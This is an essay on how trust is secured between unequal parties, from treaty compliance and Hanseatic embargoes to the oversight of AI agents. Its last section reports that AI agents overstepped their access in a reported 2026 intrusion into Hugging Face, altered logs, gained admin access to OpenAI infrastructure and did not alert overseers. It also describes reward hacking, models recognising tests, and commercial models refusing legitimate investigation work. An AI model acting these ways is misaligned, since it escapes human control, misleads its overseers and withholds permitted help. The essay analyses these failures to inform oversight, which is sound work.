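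Henkin's claim also covers occasions when a state had no wish to break the rule. Suppose a powerful state makes 10,000 decisions a year to which rules apply, and is tempted to break a rule in 100 of them. If it gives in half the time, it complies 99.5% of the time overall but only 50% of the time when it is tempted. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway.

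A better test is a rule that requires the stronger side to give up something substantial. In 2002 the ICJ awarded the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, although Nigeria had troops there and about eight times Cameroon's population. Nigeria objected at first, but it withdrew its soldiers in 2006 and completed the handover two years later, though Cameroon couldn't have forced it to. However, the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, had mediated for years, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany witnessed the withdrawal agreement, so Nigeria had reason to care what stronger countries thought. Bakassi counts against the strong thesis, but less clearly than if those countries had not been involved.

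### Why strong states comply

Reciprocity explains much of this compliance. The United States could defeat almost any country in a war, but its diplomats abroad are as exposed as anyone else's, so even a small state is nearly its equal on diplomatic immunity. Reciprocity can also end compliance. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals. The United States then stopped sharing data with Russia, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

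In trade, a country can retaliate effectively only if it buys enough from the offender. Bown (2004) found that governments accused of breaking trade rules opened their markets more when the complainant could retaliate against more of their exports. Brazil won the right to retaliate against American cotton subsidies in 2009 and published a list of American goods it would tax. The United States agreed to pay $147 million a year to a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers, and later another $300 million to end the dispute. Antigua had a similar right to retaliate against the United States but got nothing. President Bush dropped his steel tariffs in 2003 after the EU threatened tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, chosen partly to hurt states he needed to win.

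Reputation can't explain that difference by itself, because other governments could see the United States breaking its word to Antigua too. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a state has several reputations. A government that breaks a promise about gambling to a small island can still seem reliable on military alliances or on trade with large partners.

Domestic courts can make a strong state obey because its own officials carry out the courts' orders. In 2006 the US Supreme Court struck down President Bush's military tribunals at Guantánamo, partly because they violated the Geneva Conventions. It could do so because Congress had written the laws of war into an American statute. Two years later the justices held that Texas didn't have to follow an ICJ judgment about Mexican prisoners on death row, since Congress hadn't made such judgments binding in American courts. Texas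 executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs because they broke an American law. When he replaced them with temporary tariffs, WTO members could only meet to question the new ones (Moroses (2026), in *US Fields Questions On Temporary Global Tariff At WTO*).

Strong states also comply because they have more say over the rules. After losing a WTO case to Antigua, the United States announced that it was withdrawing its trade commitment on gambling. WTO rules allow this if a country compensates the members affected, and the United States soon reached deals with the EU, Canada and Japan.

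The United States has gone further by blocking all new appointments to the Appellate Body since 2017. By December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear appeals, and it now has none. American officials complain that its judges exceeded their powers, and some other governments partly agreed. But a country that loses a case can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that has no judges. The United States did this in February 2026 over tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). By September it had blocked new appointments for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. The EU, China, Japan and others have set up their own arrangement for appeals, which binds only the countries that join.

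All four explanations probably play some part, but none of them would have helped Antigua much. It bought too little from the United States to matter, and it could neither use American courts to enforce the ruling nor stop the Americans from changing their promise. The record suggests that a weak country can rely on a strong one to obey the rules in most matters, but has reason to worry when a rule becomes burdensome for the strong one and no larger country has the same complaint.

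### Nuclear weapons as an equaliser

A weak state can also protect itself by becoming dangerous. The American economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a country with nuclear weapons can do terrible harm to an enemy without defeating its army first. Poisoned arrows similarly let a weak man in a foraging band seriously harm a stronger one.

Suppose that overthrowing a small country's government is worth 5 to a large one, and that the small country's army can inflict losses of 2. The large country would gain by attacking. If the small country could instead destroy cities worth 1,000, even a 1% chance of that would make the expected loss 10, which is more than the large country would gain. The threat is believable because a government about to fall has little left to lose.

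North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, but it had about 50 nuclear warheads by 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and nobody has invaded it. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003 and fell in 2011 after NATO bombed his forces. North Korea's government said at the time that Libya had been tricked into disarming. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for promises to respect its borders, including one from Russia, which later invaded. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, though, so it isn't clear that Ukraine could have used the weapons. In 2026 the United States seized Venezuela's president and fought a war with Iran, and neither country had nuclear weapons.

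These cases don't prove that the bomb made the difference, since North Korea also has China next door and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. Trying to build a bomb can also be dangerous. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, when it had no nuclear weapon to deter them.

Nuclear weapons also give only narrow protection. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, and Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia, another nuclear power, in 2024. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2013 that countries with nuclear weapons were no better than others at using threats to make an opponent give something up. If Antigua had a bomb, nobody would believe a threat to destroy an American city over $21 million a year.

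Nuclear weapons bring back the kind of equality Hobbes described, in which even the weakest can kill the strongest. But trust institutions depend on states being able to act together to restrain any one of them, and nuclear weapons make that harder. The UN Security Council banned North Korea from testing nuclear weapons in 2006, and North Korea has tested five since. In March 2024 Russia, which had been buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

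## Which ways of securing trust do not need superior force?

Nuclear weapons let a weak country deter a strong one, but most weak parties have no such threat. Medieval merchants still took their goods to towns whose rulers could have seized them, and bankers lent large sums to kings whom no court could force to repay. These merchants and bankers relied on the stronger party wanting something from them or having something to lose. The table sorts the main ways of securing trust by what the weaker party needs.

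| Mechanism | What the weaker party needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive punishment | Allies who are together stronger than the wrongdoer | He can resist, hide, act too fast or swamp them with offences |
| Withdrawal of cooperation | Something the stronger party wants, and the ability to stop supplying it | The stronger party no longer wants it, finds another supplier or takes it by force |
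| Reputation | Other people who hear what happened and can refuse to deal with the cheat | They don't hear, don't care or have no alternative |
| Bonds and hostages | Something the stronger party values, held where it can't be recovered by force | Cheating is worth more than the bond |
| Verification | Access, and enough knowledge to understand what it finds | The stronger party refuses access, or nobody acts on the findings |
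| Mutual dependence | A part in the stronger party's own success | The stronger party learns to do without it |
| Internalised values | A stronger party that cares about treating it well | The values are missing, change or don't extend to the weaker party |

Only the first of these works by overpowering somebody, but force can lie behind the others too.

### Why a ruler could cheat one merchant at a time

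Around 1241 in Boston, England, after a quarrel over a debt, English traders broke into the lodgings of a group of Flemish merchants, beat them and took the silver cups from their table. The merchants' home towns could seldom send soldiers to help, because the distances were long and stone castles gave defenders the advantage. Rulers also had reason to worry, since poor protection meant "many merchants are put off from coming to this land", as Edward I noted in 1283.

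Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, asked why a ruler would keep a promise to protect foreign merchants once they had arrived. A merchant whom the ruler cheated could refuse to come back, but in a busy port the ruler would lose almost nothing, because other merchants would pick up most of that merchant's trade.

Suppose that 100 merchants bring a town trade worth 1,000 a year. The ruler takes 100 in tax and spends 50 protecting them, so he keeps 50. With 99 merchants, trade would be 999.9. If the ruler leaves one merchant unprotected, he saves 0.5 this year. If that merchant never returns, the ruler loses 0.005 in every later year, and the losses would take a century to cancel the gain. If two of the merchant's friends also stay away, the ruler loses 0.045 a year, which would still take about 11 years to cancel the gain.

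If all 100 merchants stay away, however, the ruler loses 50 a year to save 0.5. Even if he cheated all of them at once, he would save only 50, and he would lose that much every year afterwards. In the model, a complete embargo deters him if

cost of protection ≤ (tax − cost of protection) × weight he gives to future years.

In the example, the cost and the ruler's profit are each 5% of trade, so the embargo works on any ruler who cares at least as much about all later years together as about this one.

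A merchant guild could organise such an embargo. Its officials heard complaints, decided whether a town had broken its word and told members when to stop trading. This helps explain why powerful rulers let foreign merchants set up guilds in their towns. A ruler attracted more trade if merchants could punish him together, just as Myerson's leader gains supporters by letting them meet at a court that can depose him.

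Guilds had to control their own members, though, because breaking an embargo could be very profitable. If only ten merchants in the example kept trading, trade would fall to 190, and losing one of them would cut it to about 172. Cheating one merchant would save the ruler 0.95 but cost him about 0.9 in every later year, so he would have good reason to treat the ten well and could make believable offers to anyone who ignored the guild.

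### Three embargoes against Bruges

*Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a later version of the argument, describes the German merchants who traded in Bruges, one of northern Europe's main markets. In 1280 they and most of the other foreign merchants left for the nearby town of Aardenburg in protest at their treatment. They returned two years later, after Bruges agreed to new terms. Bruges then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards, who were well organised, but kept mistreating the Germans. The Germans' office in Bruges could give orders only to merchants there, not to those in Germany who might have broken an embargo.

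That had changed by the next embargo, from 1307 to 1309. In 1284 several German towns had stopped trading with Norway after Norwegians plundered a German ship. Bremen refused to join, so the other towns shut its merchants out of all the German trading offices abroad. Now that they could punish a whole town, the Germans forced Bruges to keep its agreements without help from other foreigners, and trade grew for the next fifty years.

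The German towns, by then allied in the Hanseatic League, stopped trading with Bruges again in 1358, mainly because it wouldn't compensate them for losses in the war between England and France. Any town or merchant that broke the embargo would lose its membership permanently. Bruges offered special privileges to Cologne, a member, and to Kampen, which didn't belong. Kampen accepted, but Cologne refused. In 1360 Bruges gave in, and the new agreement spelled out the merchants' rights in enough detail that neither side could twist its meaning.

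The league won without attacking Bruges, which was strong enough to rob any merchant inside its walls. But some embargoes relied on force. In 1284 the German towns posted ships in the straits off Denmark to stop their own merchants smuggling food to Norway, where famine broke out. The penalty for breaking an embargo against the Russian city of Novgorod was death. An embargo could work against a ruler stronger than the merchants, but the league had to be stronger than any one of its members.

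Scholars dispute how much of this discipline guilds needed. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) argues that guilds had to be able to limit their membership, but didn't have to force members to respect an embargo. Membership could also be valuable enough to keep merchants loyal, because many guilds had exclusive rights to sell in their home towns. If these rights brought a merchant 10 a year, and smuggling brought him 30 once, expulsion would wipe out his gain in three years.

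An embargo could also extract a promise without making it reliable. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders, and Genoa banned trade with him. Four years later he promised compensation and better treatment, and the traders went back. Robbers then took their goods and killed many of them. When a later ruler invited the Italians to return, they decided a promise wasn't enough.

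### The bankers of Philip II

Philip II, who ruled Spain from 1556 to 1598, was the strongest monarch in Europe and almost always at war. His income was unreliable, because treasure from the Americas supplied as much as 40% of it in some years and almost nothing in others. He therefore borrowed constantly, and he stopped paying his bankers four times.

Drelichman and Voth's *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* (2011) uses 438 loan contracts to work out why bankers kept lending to Philip II of Spain. In 1575 he suspended payments on 12.3 million ducats, nearly two years' revenue. A group of Genoese families, who provided about two-thirds of his short-term loans, stopped lending. The king offered some of them better terms on their old debts in return for new loans, but reached no deal with any of them. In 1577 he agreed to repay an average of 62% of what he owed, and the bankers lent him another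 4.2 million ducats.

The Genoese had made it hard for any one banker to desert the others. They lent in overlapping partnerships, married into one another's families and often held one another's collateral. In 1569, for example, two bankers lent the king 80,000 ducats on the understanding that six other Genoese would repay half of it for him. If the two had later made a private deal with him, the six could have kept that half.

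The Fuggers, a German banking family outside the group, could have weakened the Genoese position by lending to the king. The king was still paying the Fuggers because he needed them to send money to his army in Flanders, and their agent in Spain wanted to lend him more. Hans Fugger objected in a letter of September 1576 that the Spaniards would "suck us dry" and then treat the family as they had treated the Genoese. His worry was reasonable, because the king needed more money than the Fuggers could supply. He would have to settle with the Genoese eventually, and then he could safely default on the Fuggers.

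The bankers also tried something closer to punishment by refusing to transfer the king's money to Flanders. This failed because the Fuggers and others moved the money for him. Some historians have blamed the refusal for the Spanish troops' mutiny and sack of Antwerp in 1576, but Drelichman and Voth found that the king had sent 300,000 écus for the mutineers that summer, more than twice what he owed them.

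The bankers made default expensive enough that Philip came back to negotiate, though they didn't make him keep his promises. They lost more than a third of what he owed them in 1577 and about a fifth after his last default in 1596. He may have settled in 1577 partly because he could afford to, since his income from sales taxes had nearly tripled the year before. Drelichman and Voth (2011), in *Serial Defaults, Serial Profits*, calculate that lending to him was profitable overall even on pessimistic assumptions.

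Withdrawal works only while the strong party wants what the weak party supplies. Philip would have had much less reason to settle if he had made peace, or if the silver had arrived on time every year. The United States could ignore Antigua because it sold so little there, and Gauthier's freed slaves were safe only because their former masters still wanted their work.

### Having somewhere else to go

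The merchants of Bruges could move to Aardenburg if they disliked the terms they got. A person who has nowhere else to go has to accept whatever terms he gets, even if the other party would be worse off without him. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) argue in *A mutualistic approach to morality* that this freedom to leave is the difference between fair shares and a contest of strength.

Suppose two people catch 100 fish a day together, and the stronger one decides how to divide them. If the weaker one could catch only 5 fish alone, he may accept 6. If he could join another boat and get 50, the stronger one has to offer him 50 or find a new partner. Likewise, someone who puts in three times as much effort should get three times as much, since he could have spent that effort elsewhere. On this account, people need equal opportunities outside the relationship more than equal power within it.

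The option to leave would make parity of strength much less important if the strong couldn't stop the weak from leaving, but they often can. More than two and a half million people moved from East to West Germany before the East German government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop them. Similarly, leaving a violent man may be safe only if someone prevents him from following.

Experiments suggest that being able to leave a bad partner encourages cooperation. In *Partner choice versus punishment in human Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2016), Barclay and Raihani had people play repeatedly, and those who could change partners cooperated more than those who could not. Being able to leave could also make cheating easier, because a cheat can leave before his partner retaliates. The computer simulations in *Repeated games with partner choice* (2025) included both effects, and players still cooperated substantially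 more when they could leave. One reason is that cooperative players stayed together, while cheats kept having to start again with strangers.

Punishing someone can also make that person less likely to choose the punisher again, as Arai and colleagues (2022) found among 519 Americans and 520 Japanese in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*. Participants who thought that people around them could easily find new partners returned favours more and punished less. These beliefs about everyday life mattered, but a hint about the game they played made no clear difference.

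Not every study finds that competition for partners makes people more generous. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022) reports that people spent no more on others when observers could choose them as partners than when observers could only watch. In all these experiments, the researchers also guaranteed that players could leave, just as the computer always collected the fines in the punishment games.

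### Reputation, bonds and hostages

Reputation lets people refuse to deal with a cheat before he has cheated them. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) explained how this could work at the medieval fairs of Champagne, where traders came from all over Europe and might never meet the same person twice. Before making a deal, a merchant could ask a private judge whether the other man had failed to pay an earlier judgment. If he had, the merchant refused to trade. A man who cheated one stranger and didn't pay the judgment could therefore lose the whole fair's business, even though the judge had no police.

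Reputation restrains a strong party only if that party needs the people who hear about its conduct. A king who wants loans has to care what bankers tell each other, but a company that owns a town's only water supply may not care what its customers say. Reputation may also depend on force, because people need protection to speak safely.

A bond is something valuable that a party hands over in advance and loses if it breaks its word. Nobody has to catch and overpower the offender afterwards, but someone has to hold the bond where the offender can't take it back. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's money after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia couldn't recover the money because most of it was in countries it couldn't easily attack. Russia kept fighting, so either the bond was too small or its government hadn't expected to lose it.

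Rulers used to give hostages to guarantee their promises. The English captured King John II of France in 1356 and let him go home in 1360 to raise his ransom, while French nobles, including his son Louis, stayed behind as hostages. Louis escaped in 1363. John returned to England voluntarily and died there the next year. The English could have resumed the war, but they could hardly have captured him in Paris. John said his honour required him to return, though he may also have hoped to renegotiate the ransom.

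Keeping a hostage is often itself a use of force. A hostage protects the weaker party only if the stronger party believes the weaker one would harm the hostage, which a decent person may be unwilling to do.

### Inspection needs an open door

An auditor can reassure investors about a company that is far richer than she is. Suppose it has 1,000 accounts, of which 10 are false. If she picks 100 at random, she has about a 65% chance of finding at least one false account. If the company picks the 100, it can make sure that she finds none. The audit therefore depends more on her freedom to choose which accounts to read than on how many she reads.

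If a company refuses to cooperate with an auditor, investors can withhold their money, and in most countries the law can punish the company. Without support from investors or the law, the auditor could only ask for cooperation.

Nuclear inspection can also secure trust without superior force. Countries tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what nuclear material they have, and its inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras to check that nobody has diverted any for weapons. When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them, it let the agency visit the sites and study the records. No one had to force it to do so, because it wanted other countries to believe it.

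Iran has refused to let International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. It has also never let them inspect a uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared to the agency last year (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In October the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that giving access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

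Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). That may be an excuse, but inspectors' findings could also help an enemy choose targets. The countries demanding access are much stronger than Iran, and could destroy its plants more easily than get inspectors into them. A party stronger than its inspectors would find it even easier to refuse.

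A party may refuse to prove its honesty for reasons other than guilt, so treating a refusal as an admission, as people often do, can be a serious mistake. Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors for years, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 expecting to find chemical and biological weapons. It found no stockpiles. Saddam later told an American interrogator that he had worried about looking weak to Iran.

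### When the strong need the weak

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that even a bandit may have reason to look after his victims. A bandit who is passing through takes everything, but one who robs the same villages every year does better to take only part of the harvest, leave seed for the next crop and keep other bandits out. The villagers don't have to threaten him, or even know that he depends on them, because ruining them would make him poorer.

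A ruler's dependence on his people can protect them even when nobody could punish him, but it protects only what is useful to him. Olson's bandit, who rules by force, has no reason to feed a villager who is too old to work or to let the villagers choose another ruler.

The protection that comes from being needed can disappear when the strong party finds a substitute. American farmers fed and sheltered their working animals because they needed them to plough. The country had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors had replaced most of them. Farmers no longer had much use for the animals, though they had not become any crueller.

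### Doing right when nobody is watching

A parent alone with a baby at night could do almost anything to it, yet most parents get up and feed it. Laws against neglect don't explain this well, because parents cared for babies long before such laws existed. This is probably the most common case in which the strong can be relied on to treat the weak well without being forced, and it is strong evidence against the view that trust always needs parity of power. But parents care for their own children far more than for other people's, so parental care doesn't show that the powerful would care about strangers.

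Baumard and his colleagues have a theory of why people might also come to value fairness towards strangers. They imagine a choice between two partners. Bob treats others well whenever it benefits him, and Ann does so because she thinks it right. Both have behaved perfectly so far, but Ann is the better choice because she is less likely to cheat when she could get away with it. If people can tell the difference even some of the time, Ann will get more partners than Bob, and evolution could favour people like her.

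*The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* (2016) questions whether people evolved to value fairness for its own sake. It argues that someone who calculates carefully, wants to look good and likes to think well of himself will already behave honestly most of the time. Valuing fairness for its own sake would also lead him to make sacrifices that did nothing for his reputation, so it is unclear why evolution would have added that preference.

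Bob, who cheats one time in five when he thinks nobody will find out, has good reason to look like Ann, who never cheats. Suppose half of all possible partners are like Ann and half are like Bob. Watching a partner openly doesn't help, since both types behave well when watched, and the chance that he is like Ann stays at 50%. If someone secretly gives him ten chances to cheat and he takes none of them, that chance rises to about 90%, because Bob would pass all ten tests only about 11% of the time. But if Bob can recognise the tests, as some AI models now can, passing them is no evidence that a partner is like Ann.

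People can judge each other's motives to some extent. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, found that people who had met face to face could predict each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma. Baumard and his colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 122 secondary school students guessed better than chance how generous their classmates had been in an anonymous game. They did best with their friends and with classmates they disliked, presumably because they knew them well. But the stakes in such games are small, and students have had much less practice than politicians at hiding their motives.

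The stakes matter because a patient cheat can pass every small test while he waits for a large prize. When Robert Mugabe won Zimbabwe's first election after white rule in 1980, he promised reconciliation with his former enemies and kept the head of the old government's army in his post for a time. From 1983 his soldiers killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, where his main rival had most of his support. Historians still disagree about whether power changed Mugabe or he had intended something like this from the start, and people deciding whether to trust him in 1980 had less evidence than historians have now.

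## Do the same limits apply to the oversight of AI systems?

Mostly they do, although the force gap is still small. AI agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They already work faster, and in larger numbers, than the people responsible for them can follow, and those people often can't tell why an agent did what it did. But their owners can still switch them off. The owners are in roughly the same position as Congress, which can cut the CIA's budget but struggles to find out what the agency is doing.

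### Punishing an agent

An employer can reward an employee for good results, monitor him and sue him if he cheats. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on AI agents, which make decisions that people can't interpret and act at great speed and scale. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a shopping website within a few months, but doesn't say whether it may delegate work to other agents or when it should stop and ask. A human employee would guess most of this, and his employer could question him about the rest.

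*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) considers agents more capable than people. Courts might ban such an agent from certain activities, seize its assets, or have it altered or deleted, but Kolt sees three obstacles. Developers may not want to build agents that a court can easily stop, because they would lose money when it did. If the agents are capable enough, stopping them may be impossible. Even a sanction that courts can carry out may not deter an agent whose motives are unlike those of a person or a company.

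The last obstacle is the size of the sanction, which is easy to take for granted with people because nearly everyone dislikes prison. Suppose 100 copies of an agent share a task, and each copy's only aim is that one of them finishes it. Deleting a copy that broke a rule does not set back that aim, because the other 99 can carry on. The sanction is therefore zero, and by the deterrence condition it deters none of the copies, however certain it is.

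Kolt thinks Hart's work may offer a solution. Hart argued that in a healthy legal system, people take an "internal point of view", using the rules as standards for judging their own conduct as well as other people's. An agent with this attitude would obey the law even when nobody was watching, and would respect its purpose as well as its wording. Kolt contrasts this with an example from the security expert Bruce Schneier, in which someone gives an AI system all the world's financial laws and tells it to make as much money as it legally can. Schneier expected it to find loopholes that people would never notice. It is unclear whether anyone can build an agent with an internal point of view, because agents often find ways to score well on a test without having the quality it is meant to measure.

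Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, are more hopeful about deterrence. They argue that a competent agent, conscious or not, will avoid an act if the penalty would set back its goals. They worry that nobody will know which agent to punish. In their example, a household assistant makes 17 copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, and the copies consult other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because some agent in the group has used a defence contractor's network without permission. Several of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility.

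Arbel and colleagues separate two tasks. The first is tying each act to a human who can answer for it, which is like the checks banks make on their customers. The second is sorting the agents into lasting units with consistent goals, which is much harder because agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It would hold money and computing power, and could act legally only by using a secure digital certificate. Agents running an A-corp would need its resources to pursue their goals, so they would share control only with agents they trusted and would avoid lawsuits that cost it money.

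Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, consider an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship, which a court can arrest and sell to pay a claim. Maritime law allows this because shipowners are often far away or hide behind layers of companies. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or order its software halted.

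Both proposals are sensible for agents that courts can already reach. But unlike a ship, an agent may have copies in several countries at once. An A-corp with a lot to lose has reason to behave well, but an agent could still break the law anonymously, without using its certificate. Arbel and colleagues accept that the law would have to require A-corps because too few people would adopt them voluntarily. Someone would then have to find and stop the agents that ignored the requirement.

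### How often does a weaker overseer succeed?

Some AI researchers hope that weaker AI systems that people trust can oversee stronger ones that they don't. This is one form of scalable oversight. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", and rated each model separately in each role.

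The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard rated equal to its opponent wins 50% of the time, one rated 100 points lower about 36%, and one rated 400 points lower about 9%.

Engels and colleagues also needed a measure of general ability. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead of the Guard in general ability:

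| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debating models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other villagers, which player is secretly a killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a deliberate hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the most promising, but a judge choosing between two sides would be right half the time by guessing. More encouragingly, more capable judges were better at judging debates, while more capable debaters were no better at winning them. In the code game, greater ability helped the Houdinis more than the Guards because more capable models more often wrote flawed programs that ran properly. They were no better at hiding the flaws.

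A bigger gap lowers the success rates further. If an overseer notices one violation in ten, the deterrence condition requires a penalty more than ten times the gain, and even that deters only an agent that minds the penalty.

One remedy is to close the gap in steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so extra steps help only if Guards have an advantage over Houdinis of equal ability. Suppose the whole gap is 400 points and skill at the game rises one for one with general ability. Without any advantage, Guards succeed about 9% of the time in one step and about 6% in two. If Guards have an advantage of 300 points, one step succeeds 36% of the time, two steps 41%, and four steps 33%. Even 41% is very low for a safety measure. Engels and colleagues point out that American rules require aircraft to have a fatality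 rate below one per 100,000 hours.

The exact percentages don't mean much for today's systems. The models are now old, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The flaws in the code were often obvious to people, while real flaws can be spread over many files. Real debaters might also collude against the judge.

The results still suggest what kind of oversight could work despite a very large gap in capability. Engels and colleagues found that skill at a game stops improving once a player has mastered it. In one game, two players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever says 21 wins. Once a model has found the winning strategy, a cleverer opponent has no advantage over it. Similarly, a program that checks a mathematical proof line by line can catch a mistake by a prover far more capable than any human. Most of what people want AI agents to do, such as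 running a business honestly, is much harder to check.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models, using agents that were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that, without human instruction, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

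The dates of the attack come from Hugging Face, as reported in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Most of the other dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent communicating, and agents using the internet, without permission |
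| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 9–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

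OpenAI made the connection a week after the intrusion had ended, which shows the gap in speed. The gap in numbers was also wide. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over the five days. Reviewing every message and file the agents exchanged, at one minute each, would take a person more than half a year of full-time work.

The information gap is more surprising, because OpenAI ran the agents on its own systems and kept records of what they did, but didn't know what those records meant. According to Axios, investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did. Agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the records the investigators examined.

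The June alert exposes another weakness. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets, and notes that a company able to oversee something may still not do so, because of cost or negligence. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June. Anyone might have made their mistake about an alert that looked minor, but OpenAI didn't begin stopping the tests until 19 July.

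OpenAI did have enough force. It stopped the tests and locked away the model mainly responsible. But by 19 July the agents had made some progress against this control too, gaining administrator access to part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

The threat of losing something doesn't seem to have restrained the agents much. Some that expected to fail their own tests anyway took part in risky experiments to benefit the others. Their owner, OpenAI, has faced the legal consequences. In August the attorney general of Alabama sent it a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

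### What owners can do that a court can't

A court can stop a dictator only if it finds people willing to arrest him, but a company can stop its own AI agents by cutting off their computing power. The company doesn't need a warrant, and it doesn't have to deter the agents because it can make further violations impossible. Unlike human fugitives, AI agents can't live off the land, since they need chips and electricity that people control.

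Companies can also retrain a model, whereas the state has to take a dishonest shopkeeper's wishes as given. But companies don't fully control what a model learns. OpenAI found that agents in one training run had received rewards after solving tasks in ways it hadn't intended, which may have encouraged the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

A company can test a model thousands of times before relying on it and read its written reasoning afterwards. Congress did not have this kind of access to the CIA. The tests are less informative if the model can recognise them, and the reasoning is useful only if somebody reads it.

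These large advantages make overseeing AI systems much easier today than overseeing a government, but it is less clear how long they will last. An owner can't switch off copies that run on somebody else's computers, and many companies publish models for anyone to download. Stopping a model also becomes more disruptive as more people depend on it. Hospitals and banks that had handed much of their work to AI agents would be very reluctant to turn them all off because of a suspicion.

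In August 2026 Anthropic judged in a report that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims that people didn't intend. That October METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

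METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A model's limited capability is a good reason to feel safe. Villagers don't need to know the character of a neighbour who is no stronger than they are. But this reason weakens as models become more capable, and developers are trying to increase capability as quickly as they can. Safeguards would have to improve at least as fast to keep the risk from growing.

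### Using AI systems as overseers

AI systems could close the gaps in speed and numbers because they can read as fast as agents can write. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI tools helped the company notice the intrusion and then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. OpenAI's automatic stops also rely on AI monitoring.

AI tools have given investigators uneven help. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. It had to switch to a model it could run itself. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents also relied heavily on AI tools, which sometimes missed evidence or confidently got things wrong.

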